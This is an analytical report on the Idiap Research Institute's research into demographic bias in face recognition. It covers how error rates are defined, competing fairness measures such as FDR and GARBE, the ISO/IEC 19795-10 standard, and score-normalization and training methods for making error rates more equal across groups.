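# Idiap Research Institute's work on fairness and demographic bias in AI systems

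## Idiap, trustworthy AI and the problem of unequal errors

The Idiap Research Institute is an artificial intelligence laboratory founded in 1991 in Martigny, in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its strategy for 2024 to 2028, *AI for Society*, lists the Swiss Confederation, the canton and the city as its main funders. Idiap's Biometrics Security and Privacy group works on recognising people by their faces, voices and veins, and on the attacks that fool biometric systems. The group has 14 non-permanent scientists, including doctoral students (Marcel, 2026). Sébastien Marcel has led it for nearly 16 years and also directs the Swiss Center for Biometrics, which certifies commercial products.

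Since 2020 the group has published research on how face recognition systems can make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others. Researchers call this demographic bias, or a demographic differential. They use "bias" to mean a measured difference in performance, without implying that anyone intended it.

### How a face verification system decides

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person. At an automatic border gate, for example, the system compares a fresh photograph of the traveller with the one in the passport. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software finds the face in each image and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into a feature vector, a fairly short list of numbers describing it. A formula, often the cosine of the angle between the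 two vectors, gives a similarity score, typically between 0 and 1, where higher means more alike. If the score reaches a threshold the operator set in advance, the system treats the images as a match and the gate opens.

The network has no built-in information about this traveller. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes such networks as generic extractors of identity information, which are mostly used on people who were not in their training data.

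The system can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a genuine pair (two images of the same person) or accepting an impostor pair (two images of different people). The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs it rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Operators usually decide what FMR they can tolerate, say one in a thousand, and then pick the threshold that produces it on a reference set of impostor pairs.

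Who is harmed by an error depends on how the system is used. On a phone, a false non-match locks out the owner, who can usually fix it by trying again, while a false match lets a stranger in. At a border gate, a false non-match delays an honest traveller, while a false match admits someone using another person's passport, which mainly harms the state. In a police search, the software compares one photograph with a whole gallery, so a false match can harm someone who never used the system. Grother and colleagues list false accusation and detention among the possible results. A false non-match in such a search benefits the person the police are looking for.

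In a recent example, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Osorio accuses the detective of relying solely on a face recognition match, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen such arrests in recent years. A wrongful arrest is not by itself evidence of demographic bias, since a false match can happen to anyone, but bias makes false matches more likely for some groups than for others.

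Police investigators, however, often set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a human to review. Grother and colleagues consider differences in the algorithm's false match rate immaterial here, because the search returns the list regardless. The outcome then depends on how well the reviewer judges the faces, and they cite evidence that people often do this poorly.

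### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a system has a threshold of 0.50, and a tester runs five genuine and five impostor pairs from each of two groups. The scores below are invented. Group B's scores are group A's with 0.10 added.

| | Genuine scores | Impostor scores | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.48, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.42 | 20% | 0% |
| Group B | 0.58, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52 | 0% | 20% |

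Within each group, the system separates genuine from impostor pairs perfectly. A threshold of 0.46 would give group A no errors, and 0.55 would give group B none. But group B still has its false match at 0.46, group A still has its false non-match at 0.55, and no single threshold eliminates both errors. The system therefore turns away members of group A and mistakes members of group B for one another, even though it separates pairs equally well within each group.

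NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page where the agency posts its current results, attributes the false match gaps that persist even with good photographs to this kind of displacement. *Fairness in Biometrics*, a paper from Idiap (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020), gives an example of false non-matches. It uses a standard face recognition network with a threshold of −0.5298 (the network's scores run below zero) and genuine pairs picked because their scores lay near the average for their sex. The two female pairs scored −0.6445 and −0.6307, so the system rejected both. The two male pairs scored about −0.16 and passed easily. Four hand-picked pairs prove little about the size of the gap, but they are not outliers, since their scores are close to the averages.

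De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object to giving each group its own threshold because this means treating people differently by group, which may be unethical. It also requires the system to identify which group a person belongs to, and it can make more mistakes in doing so for some groups than for others. In practice, the vast majority of biometric systems use one fixed threshold.

### Which kind of fairness

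Machine learning researchers sort most definitions of fairness into three families. For verification they come out as follows:

- **Independence** (also demographic parity) requires the system to declare a match equally often in every group: P(match | group) is the same for all.
- **Separation** (also equalized odds) requires every group to have the same FMR and the same FNMR: P(match | truth, group) is the same for all, where "truth" is whether the pair really is genuine.
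- **Sufficiency** requires a given decision or score to be equally reliable in every group: P(genuine | decision, group) is the same for all.

The separation criterion fits verification best, and de Freitas Pereira and Marcel adopt it. They call a system fair if its false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) at a given threshold are the same for all groups. Their Fairness Discrepancy Rate combines the largest gaps between groups in the two rates into one number.

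The alternatives, independence and sufficiency, can fail even when the software handles both groups identically. Suppose a system has an FMR of 1% and an FNMR of zero in both groups, but impostors make up 1% of attempts in group A and half of attempts in group B. The system accepts about 99% of attempts from group A and about 50% from group B, so independence fails. A declared match is wrong about once in 10,000 times in group A and once in 100 in group B, so sufficiency fails too. Both failures come from the difference in the share of impostors, which face recognition engineers don't control.

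Idiap's papers are not quite consistent about which fairness criterion they use. In *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, Kotwal and Marcel (2023) start from demographic parity, also called independence. But their measures treat genuine and impostor scores separately within each group, which only makes sense if it matters whether the two samples in a pair really come from the same person, as it does in separation.

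In the same paper, Kotwal and Marcel take a side in a disagreement over whether to compare groups' errors or their scores. Groups can differ in their error rates at a given threshold (a differential outcome) or in their score distributions before any threshold applies (a differential performance). Grother and colleagues consider a difference in scores inconsequential unless it leads to a difference in errors. Kotwal and Marcel disagree. They argue that errors come from a small number of extreme pairs, while fairness should concern every pair, and that an operator can move the threshold at any time. They illustrate this with two synthetic systems of nearly the same accuracy, one of which has visibly worse score distributions for one group.

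The NIST position is right for someone at a gate today, who is affected only by whether the system lets them through. But a gap in scores between demographic groups is a fair warning to a buyer who may later tighten the threshold. By 2025, Kotwal and Marcel were recommending that evaluators report both outcomes and score gaps.

### Why the errors differ

In 2019 Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, and false non-match rates usually by a factor of less than three. Those figures are now old, and *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors, including cultural norms*, Biometric Update's trade-press account of the Idiap review, reports that the most accurate algorithms show very low differentials in NIST's latest testing. The causes of the differences remain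 an open question, and Kotwal and Marcel devote much of their review to them.

Imbalanced **training data** seems to explain only part of the gap between groups. Most algorithms in the 2019 test had high false match rates on East Asian faces, but a number of those from Chinese developers had low ones, presumably because they were trained on different faces. However, the studies in the review mostly find that balancing the data doesn't close the gap. Klare and colleagues reported in 2012 that training on more female and Black faces helped those groups but didn't remove the disparity. Wang and colleagues still found gaps in 2019 after training on race-balanced data, and Albiero and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of men and women didn't help with the gender gap. Gwilliam and colleagues got a smaller racial gap from a training set skewed towards African faces than from a balanced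 one.

Kotwal and Marcel conclude that dataset imbalance is not the only cause of unfairness, and that correcting it does not fully solve the problem. They also note that the easy way to balance a dataset, discarding images of the majority group, can make the system less accurate for everyone.

**Image capture** has better evidence behind it, at least for false non-matches. The 2019 NIST test allows a comparison close to a natural experiment. On police mugshots, taken with a standardised set-up, African American and white faces had the lowest false non-match rates. On photographs taken more hastily at US border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. NIST attributes such errors to poor lighting that under-exposes dark skin and to cameras that are not adjusted for very tall or very short people, which leaves the face at an angle in the photograph.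 Among the studies in the review, Krishnapriya and colleagues narrowed the gap between African American and Caucasian subjects by improving image quality, mostly because fewer genuine pairs got very low scores.

This is hard to separate from **skin tone**. Lu and colleagues compared five skin-tone groups and found the lightest easiest to verify and the darkest hardest. Krishnapriya and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that darker skin causes more errors. The Maryland Test Facility, a US government-backed laboratory, found that the amount of light the skin reflects predicted performance better than race did. The strength of the effect varied a lot between camera systems, which again suggests that the capture equipment causes much of the disparity. Most studies estimate skin tone from the photographs themselves, so bad lighting can distort the estimates. Kotwal and Marcel find no consensus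 that skin tone is the main cause of the unequal errors.

The review groups hairstyle, beards and make-up as "soft" attributes. Long hair covers part of the face, leaving the network fewer pixels to work with, and researchers have linked this to women's higher false match rates. When Bhatta and colleagues chose test images in which hair covered men's and women's faces about equally, the gender gap nearly disappeared. It disappeared completely when Kurz and colleagues compared men and women with the same facial attributes. But Kotwal and Marcel also list a study by Pangelinan and colleagues in which women had a higher false match rate even after controls for other factors.

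Kotwal and Marcel therefore warn against calling a system biased towards a group before isolating the actual cause. This is sound advice for researchers, since a fix aimed at sex will not work if the cause is hair. It is less helpful to the people affected, because a woman whose hairstyle raises her odds of a false match faces that risk whatever the explanation. The evidence also covers gender much better than race because, as Kotwal and Marcel acknowledge, hardly any datasets label both race and soft attributes.

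### SAFER and Idiap's promises

The review grew out of SAFER, a project on fairness and ethics in face recognition that ran from March 2022 to October 2026. The Hasler Foundation funded it, and Idiap's partners were the University of Zurich and the company SICPA, which was to test and use the results. Idiap's project description, *SAFER*, identifies two gaps to close. The "fairness gap" is the difference in errors between groups, which the researchers proposed to reduce both during training and afterwards, when the network scores pairs of images. The "ethics gap" concerns where face data comes from. Large collections consist mostly of public figures, whose demographics do not match those of the people who use the systems, and privacy law makes new collections hard to assemble. Microsoft withdrew one of the most popular collections, MS-Celeb, after a *Financial Times* investigation, but researchers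 kept using it. The project's solution was to generate large, diverse sets of synthetic faces.

Idiap was more confident about synthetic faces in 2021 than its researchers were four years later. In the 2021 press release *Fake faces for more ethics in biometrics*, it announced that a repository of fake faces "can resolve these biases". Kotwal and Marcel later reported that networks trained only on synthetic faces still lagged behind in accuracy and fairness, and cited an analysis by Huber and colleagues in which synthetic data could make bias worse.

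Most of the published work addresses the ethics gap. Of the 22 entries in Idiap's *Publications of SAFER sorted by first author*, 13 have synthetic data or synthetic faces in the title. Four have the word "demographic", and two of those are versions of the same review. The other two, both from 2024, present methods for reducing bias. One rescales similarity scores, and the other alters the input image before the network processes it. Both methods made error rates more even across groups in the papers' own tests.

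Idiap presents this work as part of trustworthy AI. In *SAFER*, a short summary of the project, Marcel (2022) uses "trustworthy biometrics" to mean technical performance combined with fairness, transparency and responsible deployment. In its strategy, Idiap commits the whole institute to UNESCO's ten ethical principles for AI, which include fairness and non-discrimination. It has also set up a Center for AI Certification, whose research covers fairness, robustness, interpretability and data tracing.

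Idiap's publication database files the review by Kotwal and Marcel under a research programme called "AI for Everyone", with "Trustworthy AI" as one of its keywords. On the programme's page, *AI for Everyone*, the institute promises "fair, participatory AI" and ways of sampling data that reflect diverse populations. But most of the page is about letting people, especially those from underrepresented communities, help design the systems they will use. The page lists Marcel among the programme's researchers but does not list SAFER among its projects. Idiap does not state on the page or in the strategy how small a difference in error rates would have to be for a system to count as fair.

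## Measuring whether a biometric system is fair

In 2020, researchers often tested whether a face recognition system was fair by drawing a separate error curve for each demographic group, showing the FNMR at each FMR as the threshold varied. The system looked fair if the curves lay close together or had similar areas under them. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel found a serious flaw in this method. Comparing two groups at an FMR of one in a thousand means reading one point off each curve, and the two points usually belong to different thresholds. The comparison therefore describes a system with a separate threshold for each group, whereas a border gate uses one threshold for everyone.

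In the earlier example of two groups whose scores differ by a constant 0.10, the two curves would be identical, even though the groups have different error rates at the shared threshold. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel make the same point with two simulated systems, each with three groups of users, whose six error curves nearly coincide. They then give each system a single threshold that accepts about one in a thousand impostor pairs from a mixed reference set. At that threshold, every group in the first system has an FNMR of 0.3%, while the groups in the second have FNMRs of 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.1%.

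### The Fairness Discrepancy Rate

Their alternative, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), is a single number for a threshold that all groups share:

FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

A is the largest gap in FMR between any two groups, and B is the largest gap in FNMR. An FDR of 1 means there is no gap in either rate. A includes only impostor pairs from within the same group, such as two different Black men, because systems confuse people from different groups much less often.

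The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches matter compared with false non-matches. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel leave the choice to whoever deploys the system. They suggest a low value for a bank's cash machines and a high one for border control, where a false match is critical. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, they explain that they use differences rather than ratios because at some thresholds a group has no errors, and a ratio would then require dividing by zero.

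One of their own results shows how the calculation works. They ran ArcFace, an open-source face recognition network, on MEDS II, a face database from NIST, with a threshold meant to let through 10% of impostor pairs. The FMR was 0.162 for Black men and 0.106 for white men, and there were no false non-matches. With α at 0.5:

FDR = 1 − (0.5 × 0.056 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.972

At a stricter threshold, meant to let through 1% of impostor pairs, FMR fell to 0.026 for Black men and 0.008 for white men. FDR rose to 0.991, indicating a fairer system, even though Black men's FMR had gone from one and a half times that of white men to more than three times.

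### Four systems on three databases

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel compared three neural networks and a commercial product from Rank One. They summarized each system with the area under FDR, which is the average FDR over a range of thresholds, again with α set to 0.5.

| System | MEDS II (race) | MORPH (race) | MOBIO (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.959 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| ArcFace | 0.991 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
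| ResNet-50 | 0.985 | 0.926 | 0.92 |
| Commercial product | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

ArcFace came first in both race tests and a close second in the gender test, although its developers had not trained it for fairness. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel think its training method may explain this, because it places images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart, which leaves more room for a threshold that suits every group. Their explanation is plausible, but ResNet-50 was trained the same way and came last on MOBIO. The networks also differ in design and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training method.

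The areas for MORPH and MOBIO also mostly reflect loose thresholds. ArcFace's 0.96 on MOBIO comes from averaging over the FMR itself, so nine tenths of the range consists of FMRs between 1% and 10%, which few operators would accept.

The samples were also small. MEDS II contains 518 people, but only 256 have more than one photograph, and the test used 223 of them, all men (109 white and 114 Black). MOBIO has 152 people, mostly Europeans. The researchers chose these databases because their fairly controlled capture conditions would reduce the effect of pose and lighting on the comparison. That choice is sensible for trying out a new measure, but a lead of one or two hundredths in the table is weak evidence that one system is fairer than another.

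De Freitas Pereira and Marcel use FDR only to rank systems and do not set a threshold above which a system counts as fair. They found no legal or technical basis for such a threshold in biometrics. The nearest precedent was a US employment guideline that allows the probability of selection to differ by up to 20% between groups, which they considered unrealistic for a verification system.

### How little false matches count

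The main criticism came from the Maryland Test Facility. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) used error rates for 126 algorithms, copied by hand from a 2019 NIST report. The rates cover eight demographic groups in police mugshots, at one threshold per algorithm. With α at 0.5, over 95% of the FDR values calculated from them fell between 0.9 and 1.

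The gap in FMR between groups has little effect on FDR because FMR is so much smaller than FNMR. For one algorithm in the audit, FNMR ranges from 1.29% to 6.54% across the groups, and FMR from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The highest FNMR is about five times the lowest, and the highest FMR is about fifty times the lowest, but the differences are 0.0525 for FNMR and 0.00049 for FMR. Eliminating the FMR gap would raise FDR only from 0.9735 to 0.9738.

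The two gaps would count equally in this example only if α were 0.0525 / (0.0525 + 0.00049), or about 0.991. Across all 126 algorithms, Howard and colleagues found that false matches typically made up half of the total only once α reached 0.99. A border agency that followed the advice to choose a high α and chose 0.9 would still be measuring almost entirely false non-matches. This is a serious defect because the 2019 report found the largest differences between groups in false matches.

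Howard and colleagues also examined the Inequity Rate, which NIST scientists proposed in 2021. It uses ratios:

Inequity Rate = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

For the sample algorithm, with α at 0.5, this gives about 16, and both kinds of error contribute visibly. A perfectly even system would score 1. But the scale has no upper limit, which makes values hard to compare between studies, and the rate can't be calculated if any group has zero errors. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel had avoided that problem by using differences.

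Howard and colleagues' own proposal is the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It builds on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient takes the average difference between groups and divides it by the average rate, so it doesn't matter whether the rates themselves are large or small. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. GARBE is the weighted sum of two such coefficients:

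GARBE = α × Gini(FMR) + (1 − α) × Gini(FNMR)

With only two groups, the Gini coefficient is the gap between their rates divided by the sum of the rates. For ArcFace's false matches on MEDS II, it is 0.056 / 0.268 = 0.21 at the looser threshold and 0.018 / 0.034 = 0.53 at the stricter one. The system therefore became less fair by this measure as the threshold rose, although it had become fairer by FDR. Both descriptions are correct, because a Black man's extra risk of a false match shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 1.8, while his risk relative to a white man's grew.

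GARBE met all three of the criteria that Howard and colleagues set: both kinds of error should contribute sensibly, the scale should have recognisable reference points, and the measure should work when a group has no errors. FDR failed the first, and the Inequity Rate failed the other two. Howard and colleagues also devised GARBE, which gave it an advantage. Its success on the third criterion is not quite secure, because the Gini coefficient is undefined when no group has any errors, as with the false non-matches on MEDS II. An evaluator would have to agree to treat the coefficient as zero in that case.

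Howard and colleagues themselves point out another weakness, which is that the result depends on how people are grouped. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If an evaluator merges the first two groups, the counts become 10 and 10, and the coefficient drops to 0. They therefore recommend that anyone reporting the measure also state the groups and their sizes.

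### What the international standard adopted

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel ended their paper by calling for standardisation through ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard that did not yet exist. ISO published it in October 2024 (ISO, 2024). According to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, its co-editors were Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, two of the inventors of GARBE.

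For two groups, the standard lets a tester report the difference or the ratio between their error rates. For more than two, the tester can report the Gini coefficient or the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' error rates, a worst-case measure that NIST also uses. The standard defines differences in false positives and in false negatives separately. Measures that combine the two into one figure, as FDR and GARBE do, appear in an "informative" annex, so testers don't have to use them.

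Like the Idiap researchers, ISO does not set an acceptable level of difference. It leaves that to regulators and buyers. The standard may change soon, since *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists January 2025 as the start of new work on it.

The Gini coefficient has since come into wider use. *Fair-Gate* (2026) uses GARBE to compare men and women in voice recognition. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (2025) still reports FDR, alongside GARBE. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues at the University of Zurich, Idiap's partner in SAFER, follow the standard in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), with one threshold for everyone and separate Gini coefficients for the two error rates. They add that most papers still report accuracy with a separate threshold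 for each group, the practice de Freitas Pereira and Marcel criticized in 2020. Linghu and colleagues include such figures for comparison with earlier work but strongly discourage others from using them.

Idiap's own recent work does not use FDR either. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked eight general AI models that accept both images and text to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. They compared the models on four measures of how false match rates differed between groups: the difference, the ratio, the worst-case measure and the Gini coefficient. Which model was fairest depended on the measure. On IJB-C, a large collection of photographs and video frames, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference between ethnic groups (0.020), but four other models had lower Gini coefficients.

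At a strict threshold, with an overall FMR of 0.1%, the ratio was undefined for every model that could reach that threshold on IJB-C. The Gini coefficient could still be calculated, and for two models it was 0.75, the highest value that Öztürk and colleagues' version of the formula allows with four groups. These values suggest extreme bias but may reflect two or three chance errors, because three of the four ethnic groups had 800 comparisons or fewer and the expected number of false matches in each was less than one. At strict thresholds, the number of impostor pairs matters more than the choice of formula.

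Öztürk and colleagues also found that inaccurate models can look fair. On a second set of photographs, balanced by ethnicity, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient (0.020) had an error rate of about 49%, which is close to guessing. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model, had a coefficient of 0.293. Howard and colleagues had described the extreme case, a system that rejects everybody and so has identical error rates in every group. They propose plotting accuracy against fairness and discarding any algorithm that another beats on both, which cut their 126 candidates to nine.

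A single coefficient can also improve while other errors become more common. *TEMPER* (2026) presents a method for removing information about gender and ethnicity from a network's description of a face. On IJB-C, the Gini coefficient for men's and women's false matches fell from 0.29 to 0.04. But the FNMR rose for every group and remained higher for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

### Comparing whole score distributions

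All these measures depend on a threshold, unlike the three indices that Kotwal and Marcel presented in 2022, which compare the groups' similarity scores directly. Each index equals 1 when the groups are alike.

The **Separation Fairness Index** starts from the distance between a group's average genuine score and its average impostor score. Call this distance z. With K groups, the normal version of the index is:

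SFI = 1 − (2/K) × Σ|z − mean z|

Suppose three groups have separations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5, and the groups differ from it by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.4. The index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.4, or about 0.73. A worst-group version uses only the largest deviation, and gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

The **Compactness Fairness Index** applies the same formulas to the spread of the scores, measured as the standard deviation of a group's genuine scores plus that of its impostor scores. The **Distribution Fairness Index** compares the overall shape of the score distributions by putting all of each group's scores into a 100-bin histogram and measuring how far it is from the average histogram of all groups. Because each histogram combines genuine and impostor scores, a group with a larger share of genuine pairs in the test data will have a different histogram even if the system handles all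 groups identically.

Each index also has a weighted version, for test data in which some groups are small. Weighting groups by size would give little weight to the small ones, which are often those the system treats worst, while weighting them by the inverse of their size would let a handful of samples dominate. Kotwal and Marcel's compromise is a bell-shaped curve that peaks when a group has half the data it would have if all groups were the same size, plus a constant that keeps the weights from differing too much. In their example, with groups of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 samples, the weights are about 39%, 38% and 23%. The smallest group still counts the most, although its averages are the least certain. Weighting changed the separation index only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.829 for a simulated system they call unfair and from 0.598 to 0.623 for one they call highly unfair.

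Kotwal and Marcel tested the indices only on synthetic scores, so the paper does not establish how well the indices identify biased systems in practice. The separation and compactness indices also do not detect a uniform shift in one group's scores, a limitation the researchers don't discuss. If one group's scores are all 0.10 higher than another's, both groups have the same separation and spread, so both indices equal 1, even though the shift gives the groups different error rates at a shared threshold. Separate error curves do not show this problem either, and only the distribution index would detect it.

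The separation index is again designed to measure fairness separately from accuracy. A system with a separation of 0.1 in every group would score a perfect 1, while the system with separations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.73, even though it tells people apart better in all three groups. Kotwal and Marcel present the indices as a complement to error-based measures, and the ISO standard likewise includes differences in scores alongside differences in error rates.

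## Reducing bias through scores and training

When one group's similarity scores are higher than another's, the most direct remedy is to rescale the scores after the network produces them. This requires neither retraining nor access to the network's internals, so an operator could add it to a system already in use. In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested nine ways of rescaling scores on five existing networks. The researchers worked at the University of Zurich, Idiap and the company ams OSRAM, and SAFER supported the study.

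### How score normalization works

The researchers start with a cohort, a separate collection of faces whose demographic groups they know. They compare different people from the same group and record the mean of these impostor scores, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. A new score s for someone in that group then becomes:

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

A normalized score of 2 means the two faces are two standard deviations more alike than the average pair of strangers from that group. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the impostor scores average 0.27 and 0.37, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both. After normalization, a single threshold of 1.7 avoids all errors in both groups.

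This version uses one mean and one standard deviation for a whole group. Another version compares each enrolled photograph, such as the one in a passport, with cohort faces from the holder's group, so each photograph gets its own mean and standard deviation. It adapts Z-norm, an older technique that uses the whole cohort regardless of group.

All of these versions rely on impostor scores alone. They can bring the groups' false match rates together, but they do nothing to align the genuine scores. With one network, Linghu and colleagues found that the gaps in FMR shrank while the gaps in FNMR grew. They therefore also tried two methods that use genuine pairs. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve for each group, which turns a score into an estimated probability that the pair is genuine:

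P(genuine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The numbers a and b differ by group. The other method assumes that genuine and impostor scores each follow a bell curve. It takes the share of genuine pairs that would score lower than s and subtracts the share of impostor pairs that would score higher.

### Results on five networks

Linghu and colleagues report accuracy as the true match rate (TMR), the share of genuine pairs the system accepts, which is 1 minus the FNMR. For fairness they use WERM, which applies NIST's worst-case ratio to both kinds of error:

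WERM = √(highest FMR / mean FMR) × √(highest FNMR / mean FNMR)

The means are geometric means over the groups, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. A system with equal error rates scores 1, and higher values are worse. If two groups have FMRs of 0.1% and 0.4%, the geometric mean is 0.2% and the ratio is 2. If their FNMRs are equal, WERM is √2, or about 1.41.

The table shows WERM for four ethnic groups in VGGFace2, a public collection of face photographs, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of impostor pairs overall. The networks are ordered from least accurate (E1) to most accurate (E5).

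| Normalization | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 4.01 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Per photograph, whole cohort (Z-norm) | 1.61 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 3.13 |
| Per photograph, own group | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 1.67 |
| Per group, impostor scores | 2.52 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 1.86 | 2.46 |
| Per group, Platt scaling | 2.66 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.98 |

Normalizing each enrolled photograph against its own group gave the best result. With E2, it lowered WERM from 4.01 to 1.36 and raised the TMR from 95.65% to 95.73%. With E4, it raised WERM from 1.84 to 2.16, its only failure in 28 combinations of network and test. The tests also covered gender and a second collection of faces. The simpler method, which used one mean and one standard deviation per group, lowered WERM in 24 of the 28 combinations.

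The ethnicity figures are less reliable than the gender figures. The smallest ethnic group has only about 5,200 impostor pairs, so an FMR of 0.1% means about five false matches, and a few more or fewer would change WERM noticeably. The gender test has at least 180,000 impostor pairs for each sex, and in that test every method that used group labels lowered WERM for every network.

Linghu and colleagues' tables show that some of their methods reduced verification performance. The researchers acknowledge small drops in one part of the paper, but elsewhere they conclude that "none of our methods decreases verification performance". With E1, normalizing by the new photograph instead of the enrolled one cut the TMR from 93.76% to 92.28%, so the system rejected almost a quarter more genuine pairs. Most other drops are tiny. E4's TMR, for example, fell from 96.92% to 96.84%, a difference of about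 two pairs out of roughly 2,500.

They also tried choosing the threshold from equal numbers of impostor pairs for each ethnicity. Without normalization, this raised WERM for all five networks, including from 4.01 to 6.02 for E2.

### A threshold for each group

Normalizing by group and then applying one threshold t has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. The system accepts a pair when (s − μ) / σ ≥ t. Since σ is positive, this is the same condition as:

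s ≥ μ + t × σ

If t is 1.7 in the example, members of group A need a raw score of about 0.46 and members of group B need about 0.56. Platt scaling works the same way, because its curve always rises with the score. When each enrolled photograph has its own mean and standard deviation, each also has its own threshold, which depends partly on the holder's group.

In 2026, Linghu and colleagues in Zurich found that score normalization did not change average accuracy (95.43%) or the spread between ethnic groups (0.93) when each group already had its own threshold.

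The ethical objection that de Freitas Pereira and Marcel raised to group-specific thresholds in 2020 therefore also applies to normalization. With the same raw score of 0.50, a member of group A gets through the gate and a member of group B does not. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which does not address the objection.

However, a score of 0.50 is weaker evidence of identity in group B, because the network scores strangers in that group as more similar. A single raw threshold therefore exposes group B to more false matches. The adjusted thresholds can be the fairer choice under de Freitas Pereira and Marcel's own definition, which requires equal error rates.

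Their practical objection, that the system might misjudge a person's group, is harder to dismiss. Linghu and colleagues propose recording the group at enrolment so that nobody has to classify the traveller at the gate, and they call the need for this label the group-level method's only disadvantage. Passports already record sex, but to record ethnicity, somebody would have to assign every applicant to one of a few categories. The researchers removed fewer than 30 people from the VGGFace2 dataset because their ethnicity was hard to determine, but a passport office could not exclude applicants for that reason.

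Terhörst and colleagues had already proposed a method that doesn't need demographic labels in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020). It clusters faces by appearance and adjusts the scores for each cluster. They reported reducing bias by up to 82.7%. In Linghu and colleagues' tests, the method did much worse, raising E5's WERM for ethnicity from 2.35 to 4.96.

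### Aligning scores during training

Another option is to use labels while training the network to produce aligned scores, so that the finished system needs no labels. Kotwal and Marcel did this in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Face Recognition via Regularized Score Calibration* (2024) by fine-tuning existing networks in two alternating steps.

First they freeze the network and fit a Platt curve to the scores of each demographic group. Then they freeze the curves and adjust the network for about ten passes through the data, before fitting the curves again. The quantity they minimize has three parts:

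total loss = identity loss + λ₁ × within-group loss + λ₂ × between-group loss

The identity loss is the usual penalty for mistaking one person for another. The within-group loss is high when a group's curve assigns a low probability to a genuine pair or a high one to an impostor pair, so minimizing it pushes genuine and impostor scores apart. The between-group loss is the variance of the curves' parameters across groups, so it is zero when all groups have the same curve. Because it depends only on those parameters, it can affect the network only indirectly, by pulling the curves together before the network adapts to them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fairness counts relative to recognition.

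Kotwal and Marcel tested the result on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark with about 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups. The table gives the accuracy of their largest network, iResNet100, in per cent. The spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies.

| | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 96.44 | 95.48 | 98.17 | 96.75 | 96.71 | 0.96 |
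| Tuned on VGGFace2 | 97.79 | 97.17 | 98.72 | 97.36 | 97.76 | 0.60 |
| Tuned on MORPH | 95.77 | 94.75 | 97.27 | 94.91 | 95.67 | 0.99 |

Tuning on VGGFace2 raised accuracy for every group, most of all for the Asian group, which had the lowest. Tuning on MORPH, a set of police mugshots in which about 75% of the images show Black people and less than 1% show Asian people, lowered accuracy for every group and slightly widened the spread between groups. Kotwal and Marcel still count the MORPH result as an improvement in fairness, partly because the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates fell from 2.46 to 1.92. But the ratio fell because the Caucasian group's error rate rose from 1.83% to 2.73%.

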